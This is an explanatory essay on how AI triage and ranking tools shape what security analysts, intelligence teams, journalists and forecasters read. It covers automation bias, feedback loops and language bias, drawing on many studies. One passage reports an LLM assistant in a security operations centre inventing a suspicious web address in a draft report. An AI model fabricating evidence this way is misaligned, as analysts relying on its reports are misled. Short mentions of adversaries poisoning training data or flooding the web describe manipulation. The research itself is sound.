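*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested automation bias in a national-security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained analysts, but it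 is a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI prevents over-reliance.

The rare-target effect is people's tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears, and it occurs even without a machine's verdict. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave each participant 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when tools appeared in half of the images, and 30% when tools appeared in one image in a hundred.

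The more threats the software moves to the top of the queue, the rarer they become further down, and the harder it is for a person to stay alert for the ones it missed. In the ordered phishing queues, four of the first five emails were malicious, compared with one of the last twenty.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) examines how AI advice can reduce people's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. An organisation that improves its software may therefore find that its staff check the output less carefully.

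Signal detection theory offers a rough way to compare these explanations for the phishing results. It separates how well people distinguish threats from harmless items and how readily they raise an alarm. The usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of threats flagged) − z(share of harmless items flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent cleared or would have cleared, the Control group flagged 83% of the threats and 35% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.95 + 0.39, or 1.34. The Aware group flagged 54% and 14%, which gives 0.10 + 1.08, or 1.18. The two groups were almost equally good at telling the emails apart, but the Aware group needed more convincing before it called one malicious. That fits automation bias or the rare-target effect better than reduced effort, which should have made the two kinds of email harder to distinguish.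 The calculation uses group averages and only one planted miss per analyst, so it is suggestive at best.

Some of the extra misses may have been sensible. Suppose an email has a suspicious feature that is four times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. In the Control group's queue, the odds of a threat start at 1 to 4, and the feature raises them to 4 to 4, a 50% chance. Among cleared emails, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise only to 4 to 19, about 17%. Bono's analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. An analyst would therefore expect more points from flagging an email if its probability p of being malicious satisfied 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. She should flag this email if she hasn't seen the verdict and clear it if she has.

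She would be using the accuracy figures exactly as Bono gave them, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 29-point difference to automation bias. But her judgement would no longer be an independent check on the agent, because it would already take the agent's judgement into account. If her employer thought a missed threat was a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, she should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious, including this email. An organisation that wants cleared items checked therefore needs to tell reviewers how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm.

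### People with AI compared with AI alone

Comparing analysts who have the agent with analysts who don't doesn't show how the agent would do alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together across 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. People improved the result where they were better than the AI to begin with, and tended to worsen it where the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the systems tested are now long out of date.

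The phishing trial, which came later, shows a similar pattern, though Bono does not highlight it. The agent alone found all the malicious emails in the pool, but recall fell to 88% when analysts had to confirm its verdicts. The agent with planted mistakes had an F1 of 0.80 alone and 0.77 with the analysts.

The losses came from the emails at the top of the queue. For every five flagged emails, four malicious and one harmless, analysts corrected an average of 0.46 false alarms but dismissed 0.48 real threats, in a task that valued a threat four times as highly as a false alarm. On these figures, having people confirm flagged emails did more harm than good, while having them review cleared emails gave them a chance to find threats the agent had missed. Microsoft's normal workflow keeps the confirmation step and removes the review of cleared emails. Confirmation may still be justified for other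 reasons, such as a rule that a person must approve any action that locks someone's account.

### An AI companion in a working security centre

The analysts in the phishing trial were using the agent for the first time and had at most about an hour to get used to it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) followed people who used an AI system in their daily work. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations centre, which investigates possible intrusions into the university's network. They built an LLM-based "Companion" that looks up records about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six other analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

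The analysts reused some or all of the draft text for 91% of the alerts but kept the Companion's verdict for only 67% and its recommendation for 69%. Banstola and colleagues see this gap as evidence that people accepted the system's research while making their own decisions. One group of alerts supports this interpretation. The Companion repeatedly marked a certain kind of network tunnel as uncertain, and analysts closed 15 of these alerts as benign because they knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, which the Companion could not have learned from its tools.

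The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts and changed 36 of the other 70, making 34 less serious and only two more serious. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts in such centres are harmless. But no independent analyst rechecked them, so the study could not detect a real intrusion that both the Companion and the analyst had cleared. In the phishing trial, analysts made this error far more often when they saw the agent's verdicts.

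Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts used the Companion more after it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them confirm a result without repeating the search. Analysts brought it only three alerts in its first four weeks, before the screenshots were added. In the last four weeks, the centre used it for 48% of its alerts. The researchers also changed other things, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

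A screenshot helps an analyst check the evidence in a draft, but it can't show a search the Companion should have made but didn't. Analysts sent the system a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 alerts. On one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up. Banstola and colleagues rightly count this as a sign of vigilance, but nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed.

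The Companion saved its three most frequent users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. This estimate relies on the analysts' recollections of how long the work took by hand, and on alerts they chose to give to the system. Two of the three had median times at or below their estimates for manual work. The third took 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. One analyst said that the saved time allowed a deeper look at each alert, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If that analyst always uses the system, it would be hard to find out how well they could still judge an alert alone.

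### What intelligence analysts have said

Research with intelligence analysts has relied more on their opinions of AI tools than on measurements of their accuracy. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), a report by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, examined machine learning in British national security. According to a summary by the news site UKAuthority, the report found that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on the context in which they work. It recommended giving analysts different explanations from those meant for data scientists, and involving analysts when developers build and test the models.

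Anna Knack, the report's lead author, said it is difficult to give users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance, so that they trust it to an appropriate degree. Even good information may not be enough. Members of Bono's Aware group had clear and accurate figures for how often the agent was right, and they still missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared. Trust can also have sources other than performance, and *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that it often depends on how other people interact with the AI, including its developers and those who use its outputs. The analysts in the university centre came to rely on a tool that two of their colleagues had built. Knowing the builders is a reasonable basis for trying a tool, but it is weak evidence that a particular verdict is correct.

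Some tools help analysts reason instead of giving a verdict on each document. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, in which analysts diagram their evidence and hypotheses, linking each claim to what supports or contradicts it. The software works out which hypotheses remain plausible and records where each piece of information came from. One analyst in the study thought the record of sources was important because colleagues can mistake several versions of one report for separate evidence, as some of the Ariane analysts did.

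Six British and American analysts evaluated the tool by watching a ten-minute video and answering 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most of their answers were favourable, and Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the methods could improve performance in intelligence analysis. But the analysts never used the tool on a case, so their answers reflect what they expected of it, and the study did not measure their accuracy. The statistical model of what would lead them to adopt the tool gave strange results, including that greater ease of use made it seem less useful. Toniolo and colleagues blame the small sample and call their conclusions tentative.

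One analyst called CISpaces a "forcing function" because it makes people structure their analysis. Another expected drawing the diagrams to take ten times as long, and pointed out that analysts are short of time. Three of the six thought it would suit longer-term work such as strategic analysis. The phishing agent saves people time by letting them skip evidence, while CISpaces takes more of their time so that they examine the evidence more carefully. Tools like CISpaces might reduce over-reliance, but nobody has yet shown that CISpaces does.

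### From emails to strategic analysis

Toniolo and colleagues write that strategic analysts study the long-term objectives and intentions of foreign actors, while operational and tactical analysts support specific actions and respond to events as they develop. The results from email and alerts should apply best to tactical work with many similar items and quick feedback, such as deciding which intercepted messages need an immediate response.

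The percentages probably don't apply to strategic work. Experts had established which emails were malicious, so Bono could calculate that 95% of the agent's all-clears were correct. An intelligence agency has no comparable figure for the verdict "this report can wait". It may take years to learn what a foreign government intended, and even then it may be unclear which of thousands of unread reports would have helped. An analyst therefore can't know how far to trust the verdict, and her employer can't easily tell whether she trusts it too much.

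The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Whether the item is an email or a diplomatic cable, a low score gives an analyst reason to want stronger evidence before treating it as important, and important items will be rare at the bottom of a well-ranked queue. Uncertainty about the right answer could make analysts rely on the score more, because their own judgement gives them less to weigh against it. It could also make them distrust the score, and no experiment described here tested which happens among strategic analysts.

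Strategic analysis also differs from phishing triage in that a document's importance can depend on other documents. A reviewer can recognise a malicious email by looking at that email alone, and finding that it is malicious largely settles whether it deserves the phishing team's attention. A report can be on the right subject and still be able to wait, and its importance may change when other reports come in. A reviewer who read the oyster farm's auction notice before anyone had connected used trays with the virus would probably clear it too, even without seeing its score. Hiding the score would prevent her from copying the machine's mistake, but she would still not know enough to recognise the notice as important.

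## How a queue can come to set the agenda

A reviewer who clears the auction notice makes a mistake about one document. But if the software learns from her verdict, it will rank similar notices lower, and a year later her team may be reading nothing about bankrupt farms. Here, agenda-setting means that the queue determines which questions people ask, even though nobody decided that it should.

A queue can set the agenda even under a proposal that insists people stay in charge. *Drowning In Data* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by a former US Army intelligence analyst, recommends that AI screen incoming material and pass on only items above preset relevance thresholds. It also says people should keep authority over which threats come first. But if the early signs of a threat all score below the threshold, nobody gets the chance to consider its priority.

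### Learning from what people were shown

The feedback loop begins when a system ranks reports and analysts read the ones near the top. They mark some as useful, and the system uses those marks to rank later reports. Analysts can mark only what the system showed them, so it gets no feedback on a valuable report that nobody opened. If the system counts unopened reports as rejections, it wrongly learns to rank similar reports lower.

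AIDOC learns in a similar way, but a scan covers a finite pile that an analyst with enough time could read in full. Daily reporting keeps arriving, so there is always enough new material on the favoured subjects to fill the analyst's day.

Suppose a team follows two topics, port security and aquaculture disease, and each hour of reading on either one turns up one important report on average. In the first month the team happens to spend 60 hours on ports and 40 on aquaculture, and it finds 60 important reports on ports and 40 on aquaculture. If it then divides its reading time in proportion to the number of important reports it found on each topic, it will split the next month 60 to 40 again, and every month after that. Each month's figures seem to justify the uneven split, even though the topics are equally productive.

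The split gets worse if finds affect reading time in two ways. The manager might buy sources in proportion to finds, so that more of the documents are about ports, while the software also gives each document about ports a proportionally better chance of being read. The two effects multiply, and reading time follows the square of the finds. In the second month the share for ports is

60² / (60² + 40²) = 3,600 / 5,200 ≈ 69%

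In the third month it is 84%, and in the fourth 96%, which leaves aquaculture four hours out of a hundred.

The team could discover the error by dividing the number of important reports it finds on each topic by the hours it spends on that topic. In the fourth month it spends 96 hours on ports and finds 96 important reports, and spends four hours on aquaculture and finds four, so both topics still yield one an hour. A manager who looked only at the totals would conclude that important reports on aquaculture had become rare.

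### The same loop in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem mathematically. Predictive policing software sends officers to the places where past records show the most crime. The officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go back into the software.

The researchers represented two neighbourhoods by red and black balls in an urn. Each day the model draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour.

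When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the red neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution, which depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls, r and b. With three red balls and two black, the red neighbourhood gets 60% of patrols on average, but shares from 40% to 80% are common, and the neighbourhood that started behind has a 31% chance of getting most of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, the red neighbourhood's share usually stays within about five points of 60%. A new triage system could therefore settle into a lopsided split because of a few early finds, while one with a long history would tend to keep the split it already had.

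A small real difference in crime between two neighbourhoods leads to a much larger difference in patrols. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, even a model that allocates patrols in proportion to past finds eventually sends every patrol to the second. Each visit there adds slightly more finds to the record on average, which leads to more visits.

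Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area should get police in proportion to its share of crime. An analyst who wanted only to find as many important reports as possible would be right to read only the 11% topic, if her hundredth hour on it was as productive as her first and the rates never changed. Neither condition is likely to hold in intelligence work. The tenth report on a development usually adds less than the first, and an analyst who had stopped reading the other topic would not notice if its rate rose from 10% to 30%.

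Residents also report crimes, wherever the police are. Triage has equivalents, such as a call from an embassy or a question from a minister. Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports weaken the loop without removing it, though the remaining error can be quite small. They simulated patrols in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, using crime records and estimates of drug use. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the neighbourhood with the higher estimate. When the model learned only from what officers found, it eventually sent all of them there. If it gave residents' reports equal weight, the share would be about 60% by their formula.

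That result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. The equivalent assumption is less plausible in triage, because an embassy that has never been asked about oysters is unlikely to report on them unprompted.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discounts crimes found in the places officers visit most. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the software discards 90% of the records of crimes that officers found there and 10% of those from the other. In their simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right split. A triage system could similarly give a useful report more weight if people seldom read about its topic. But weighting cannot help a topic that nobody reads about, so the correction depends on some reading time that the ranking does not control.

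The urn model tracks only counts, but triage software also uses the text of reports, so what it learns about ports may affect how it ranks shipping or smuggling. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how strong the loop is in a real intelligence organisation. It does prove that a rule most managers would consider fair, giving time to topics in proportion to their results, can produce a runaway effect.

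### What SCANAR inherits from Google

A ranking can also reflect an outsider's priorities, even if the system learns nothing from the analysts. SCANAR, the companion program that gathers news for the Innovation Observatory's scans, bases its ranking mostly on Google's. The user writes a list of search queries, and the program sends each one to Google News separately and collects up to 100 results. It merges results that have the same title and web address. For each article, it records the earliest results page on which the article appeared and the number of queries that found it. It then ranks articles by that page and breaks ties by the number of queries.

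Schmidt and colleagues include the page number in the rule because it reflects Google's own assessment of relevance, which they call a "black box". They include the number of queries that find an article because an article found by several queries probably bears on several sides of the question. Both are reasonable signs of relevance, but neither measures importance, and both can lower the rank of a report that only one obscure source carries.

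Suppose a user runs five queries about oyster disease, and only one returns the French auction notice, on page seven of Google's results. With ten results to a page, SCANAR could rank as many as 300 articles above the notice, though fewer if the queries return some of the same articles. SCANAR uses the number of queries that returned an article only to separate articles with the same best page. Even among those on page seven, the notice would be near the bottom, because only one query returned it. If Google had placed it 101st, SCANAR would never have collected it.

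A story that many outlets carry does better. Twenty copies on twenty websites have different addresses, so SCANAR lists them as twenty articles, and each can take a place near the top. (The count that breaks ties is of queries, so the copies don't raise each other's position.)

Google's choice of sources matters too. An article from the Reynolds Journalism Institute reports that news aggregators such as Google News and Apple News lean towards soft news from a narrow range of sources. The article describes these findings second-hand, but any such leaning would directly affect SCANAR's order.

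The program still has advantages over the manual searches it replaced. Analysts used to save only the articles they judged relevant, while SCANAR keeps everything it retrieves and records which queries found each item, so analysts can search an old scan for something they missed. They can also run the program on a server so that one person's search history doesn't affect the results.

### Language and machine-written text

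The auction notice is also in French, which may count against it. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia in 13 languages. An embedding model picked 50 passages in any language, and a second model, called a reranker, chose the five it ranked most relevant to the question. With one widely used reranker, most of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. The paper gives their combined share as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another.

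This would be harmless if the best evidence were mostly in those languages. To check, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, had an LLM answer from the top passages in each language separately, and counted only the best answer. The average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100 with one LLM, and the passages behind the best answers were in many languages. Part of the rise comes from giving the LLM several attempts at each question, so a fairer reranker would probably gain less. Still, useful passages were often among the 50 but ranked too low. For a question asking who played the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the top five passages were in the language of the question and didn't help, while the tenth had decisive evidence.

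Wang and colleagues also found that a reranker's relevance scores were only weakly related to the quality of the resulting answers. The correlation was below 0.2 in every test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The language of an analyst's question can also change her queue. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) found that the same documents were ranked in different orders when equivalent questions were asked in different languages. Documents that reach an LLM may then be disadvantaged again. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested LLMs that write long answers with citations and found that they cited evidence less accurately when it was not in English. The drop in accuracy averaged 8% for Spanish and 9% for French, and was largest for languages with less text available for training.

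None of these tests used intelligence reports or compared regions directly. But news from a country whose local newspapers publish in one of those languages would probably move down the queue at several steps. An analyst could easily take its low ranking as a sign that little was happening there.

Writing style can affect the order too. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search models on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with LLM versions of the same content. Five were trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant. These five ranked the LLM versions higher on every collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 comparisons. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results, and some ranked the human versions higher.

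The researchers then trained three of the other models on labelled examples, and all three shifted towards the LLM versions. They think the labels caused this, because passages that people had marked as relevant tended to be more fluent and to use more specific words, as LLM text does. A model can therefore learn to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift, because the measure of fluency was only very weakly related to the models' scores. A team should test its own model before assuming that it has the problem. If it does, a hurried note from someone in a port may rank below a smooth summary of last week's news. Huang and colleagues warn that feedback loops could then amplify the machine-written text.

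People may also try to exploit such tendencies, for example by flooding the web with content so that a claim appears to have wide support when an LLM or a search tool looks for it. Flooding could change a queue even if no analyst believed the claim, because the copies would push other reports below the point where people stop reading. Removing duplicates helps only when the software recognises the copies, and rewording them makes that harder.

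Small Wars Journal warns that adversaries can corrupt the data AI systems train on, or plan operations to stay below detection thresholds. It gives the example of Russian forces reducing what Ukrainian drones can see of them. This is good reason to expect opponents to adapt to whatever selects the material, but it is not evidence that flooding the queue has changed what any intelligence team reads.

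### Journalists and automated story-finding

Newsrooms have tried similar tools. *Computational News Discovery* (Diakopoulos, 2020) defines the practice as using algorithms to "orient editorial attention" to potentially newsworthy events or information. These tools need some measure of newsworthiness, and their designers tend to choose things that software can count.

*Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee, 2021) gives several examples. The *Washington Post*'s Lead Locator uses population size to measure how big a story is, and a British tool, the Local News Engine, looks for the names of prominent people, places and companies. Other tools search data for unusual values. *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021) criticises this approach for treating everything near the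 average as not newsworthy. Such a tool might flag a sudden jump in farm closures but ignore a closure rate that had been too high for ten years.

Diakopoulos and colleagues built Algorithm Tips, a tool that searches American government websites for documents about the use of algorithms in official decisions. Eight professional journalists used it for eight weeks, both as a starting point for particular stories and as background on the whole subject. A tool that people use for background can influence what they think the subject includes, even when they reject most of the stories it suggests.

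Other tools learn from past editorial choices. *NewsHomepages* (2025) trained models on the layouts of news homepages, where editors give the most prominent places to the stories they consider most important, and used the models to rank policies before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Of the journalists who saw the results, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. But a model that learns from an outlet's old front pages will recommend more of what the outlet already covers and repeat any neglect of particular districts or subjects.

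In an earlier test on the same city's policies, *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023), two expert journalists preferred the machine's lists to random ones 84% of the time, though almost any sensible filter should beat a random list. On a test set where one in three policies was newsworthy, the best models had an F1 of about 0.59, and the journalists, who were not from San Francisco, did almost as well. Marking every policy as newsworthy would have scored 0.50, if F1 was calculated for the newsworthy class.

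*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test for agenda-setting. The researchers used LLMs as a first filter for a reporter who covers generative AI in newsrooms. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 72 of the 75 uses of AI that the researchers had identified in 20 articles, with seven false alarms. Judging the newsworthiness of each use was much harder, even for people. Agreement between human raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

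The reporter, who was one of the researchers, then tried the system for a week and rated 20 of the 274 items it produced. At a cut-off of 4 out of 5, precision and recall were both 50%. Three of the items that both o3 and the reporter rated highly were new to the reporter, so the tool did broaden one specialist's knowledge.

The items o3 scored too high were usually vague descriptions that might become interesting with more reporting. When it scored items too low, it seemed to have given too little weight to real-world impact compared with technical novelty. Random errors would tend to cancel out over a year, but errors in the same direction add up, so a reporter who relied on these scores would gradually hear more about what AI might do in newsrooms and less about what it was already doing there. One week with one reporter is too little evidence to tell whether coverage would change, and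 o3 is now an old model, so current models may not make the same errors.

### Whether people narrow the agenda more

Human editors, managers and customers were narrowing agendas long before anyone used these tools. Diakopoulos lists influences on what becomes news, including personal biases, working routines, advertisers, governments and ideology. Money and time also limit what gets covered. In a survey of 193 journalists for *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet*, nearly all said covering legislatures was important, but only 37% felt they had the resources to do it. For the others, a flawed queue of bills might be better than no coverage.

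People can create feedback loops without software. A minister who reads three reports about ports is likely to ask a question about ports, the question becomes a requirement, and the manager moves an analyst from aquaculture to answer it. Machine ranking can also influence what people find when they search for themselves. *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation* (2023) found that newsletter writers who chose stories by hand looked for them partly on algorithmic aggregators and social media.

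Still, a shared queue has a disadvantage that separate readers may avoid. Suppose ten analysts choose their own reading, and each has an 80% chance of missing a particular report. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten read only the top fifth of the same queue, a report with an 80% chance of ranking lower has an 80% chance of being missed by everyone. Real analysts fall between these cases, because people who share the same training and read the same newspapers tend to overlook the same things. How much their oversights overlap is therefore a large part of the dispute, and an organisation could measure it by comparing what its analysts read.

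An organisation could test whether a learning queue narrows the agenda more than people do by randomly assigning similar teams to three ways of working for at least a year. The first group would choose its own reading, the second would use a fixed ranking, and the third would use a ranking that learns from the team's marks. Experts would rate the importance of a random sample of all incoming reports without knowing who had read what. Suppose 30% of the important reports in the sample were in languages other than English, compared with 15% of the important reports the first group read and 5% of those the third group read. The learning queue would then have narrowed the agenda more than people's own choices did, at least by language. If the third group's shortfall grew from month to month while the second group's stayed the same, the feedback loop would be the likely cause.

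The experts would have their own blind spots, so some of the sample would need a second rating a year or two later, when more was known. The sample would also have to be large. If one report in a hundred is important, 3,000 ratings would yield only about 30 important reports on which to compare the teams, so only a big difference between the teams would show.

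## From sorted evidence to a forecast

An analyst may finish her work once she has decided which reports matter, but a forecaster also has to turn them into a probability, such as a 10% chance of a coup within a year. Triage begins when someone chooses which questions to forecast, and the rest get no probability. A queue or search tool then selects the evidence for each forecast. Triage also influences when the forecaster revises her number, since she is more likely to reconsider it after a striking report than after a quiet week.

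### Ten alarming reports

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 10%. She knows from earlier cases that if a coup is coming, 30% of the 1,000 reports she receives will be alarming, and if none is coming, 10% will be. Her software puts the ten most alarming reports at the top of the queue, and she has time to read only those. All ten are alarming.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, works with odds:

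new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if a coup is coming) / (chance of this evidence if not)

Her old odds of a coup are 1 to 9. A report picked at random is three times as likely to be alarming if a coup is coming, so one alarming report would triple the odds. If she treats the ten reports as independent random picks, she multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The new odds are 6,561 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

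She should keep her probability of a coup at 10%. The collection holds either 300 alarming reports or 100, and in both cases the ten most alarming will all be alarming, so she was certain to see this evidence whether or not a coup is coming. The result should also have made her suspicious, because even with a coup on the way, ten reports picked at random would all be alarming only about six times in a million.

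Few people multiply odds so literally. A real forecaster might go from 10% to 40%, but she would still have no reason to move.

She needs to know how many reports in the whole collection are alarming. If her rates were exact, a count of 300 would mean a coup is coming and a count of 100 would mean none is. Real rates are rough, so the count would only be strong evidence. Even mediocre tagging software can give her a useful count. If it catches 90% of alarming reports and wrongly tags 5% of the others, it will tag about 305 reports when a coup is coming and about 135 when none is. She only has to compare the count with earlier counts from the same tool.

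Clustering can also supply a count, but either method fails if it counts repeats as separate reports. Suppose no coup is coming and 100 reports are alarming. If 200 websites reprint one of them, the count rises to 300, the number she expects before a coup. Merging the copies brings the count back to 100.

A random sample of ten reports would also help. If three were alarming, she should raise her probability to about 34%, and if only one was, she should lower it to about 3%. She can therefore learn more about the general level of alarm from ten random reports, even if most are dull, than from the ten most alarming ones.

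Reports at the top of the queue can still contain real evidence in their details. Suppose one describes armoured vehicles moving into the capital at night. The analyst should ask how often a collection of 1,000 reports would contain such a claim when no coup was coming. If one collection in ten would contain it then, compared with one in two before a coup, the report multiplies the odds of a coup by five and raises the probability from 10% to 36%. The size of the collection matters because if software scans a hundred times as many reports, the top ten will be more frightening even if the country is no more dangerous.

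Errors of this kind can build up from day to day. If each morning's queue leads her to raise the odds by a tenth, her 10% becomes 66% after 30 days. Meanwhile, her estimate should be falling as time passes without a coup. If the risk is spread evenly over the year and six months go by without a coup, the chance of one before the year ends is about 5%. No one files a report when nothing happens, so the queue never prompts her to make that revision.

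### How Sentinel scans the news

Sentinel, a small non-profit team led by Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur, looks for early signs of global catastrophes. Sentinel says its weekly newsletter draws on millions of news items, which LLMs prioritise before forecasters read them and add probabilities.

In *Eye of Sauron*, NunoSempere describes how the team's software collects items from Google News, GDELT (a database of world news), a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page, among others. LLMs filter the items, and the software clusters what remains. A person then filters the clusters further, and the forecasters discuss the results.

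The filter looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors. It tests for importance, whereas most of the filters described so far test for relevance. Precursors are difficult to identify because the LLM has to judge whether something as small as a few unexplained cases of pneumonia could lead to more than a million deaths.

The person checking the clusters can mark a whole cluster as processed with a single command, or hide every item that contains a keyword. NunoSempere recommends the keyword filter for clearing duplicates quickly. One person could hardly keep up without these shortcuts, but they would also hide an unusual report inside a familiar cluster.

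Cost also affects what the forecasters see. In *Sentinel* (2025), rai and NunoSempere consider monitoring 100,000 Reddit forums, at about 50 cents each for a shallow reading. One pass would cost $50,000, a hundred times the team's monthly spending at the time on AI models and similar services. They found that a cheaper model could do the first pass and still pick up useful signals, leaving the expensive models to refine the results. However, this means that the weakest model discards the most material.

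Scanning on this scale makes the selection effect hard to avoid. Suppose one harmless item in 100,000 looks like a convincing sign of catastrophe. A team that scans two million items a week will find about 20 of them every week, even when nothing is wrong. Its forecasters need to know how many such items turn up in a normal week before they can tell whether this week is worse.

Sentinel had five part-time forecasters in late 2025, and their Brier score was 0.178. The score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. As rai and NunoSempere acknowledge, the figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the questions were. It also covers only questions that somebody asked, so it can't reveal a danger that the filters removed.

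The forecasters have agreed to help build software that captures their skills. They would then spend less time on the news and more on deciding what the tools should look for.

### What AI forecasters do with the evidence

In the most advanced systems, software does both the triage and the forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system launched several AI agents to search the web, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because nobody will know the answer until 2040.

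A list of 212 sources shows what a system used, but not what it left out. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen considers speed and thoroughness the main advantage of AI agents. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. But such agents can't always open web pages that people can read, and they sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. A person checking the forecast could look for an important source the agent couldn't open.

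### AI and human accuracy in 2026

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems on two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions by filling templates with data series such as share prices or counts of conflict events. Market questions come from public forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from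 superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of superforecasters in preliminary results.

The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. This makes them statistically indistinguishable but doesn't show that they are equal, because the data are also compatible with a modest lead for either side. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they compare on newer questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

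Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison also made the superforecasters look worse than they are. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though their usual method depends on discussion and updating. The company sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the benchmark did not test superforecasters at their best.

Its other complaint concerns market prices, which raise a question about whose judgement the benchmark measures. On market questions, human and AI forecasters alike could see the price on the platform ten days before their forecasts were due. A price already combines what many other people have read and concluded. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, calculated that a forecaster who simply copied it would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index. The superforecasters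 scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (That test was slightly harsh, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw.)

Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own basic models with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. These models lack the leading systems' search tools, so the gap exaggerates how much the best AI forecasters depend on prices. But early in a crisis, there may be no market price to use.

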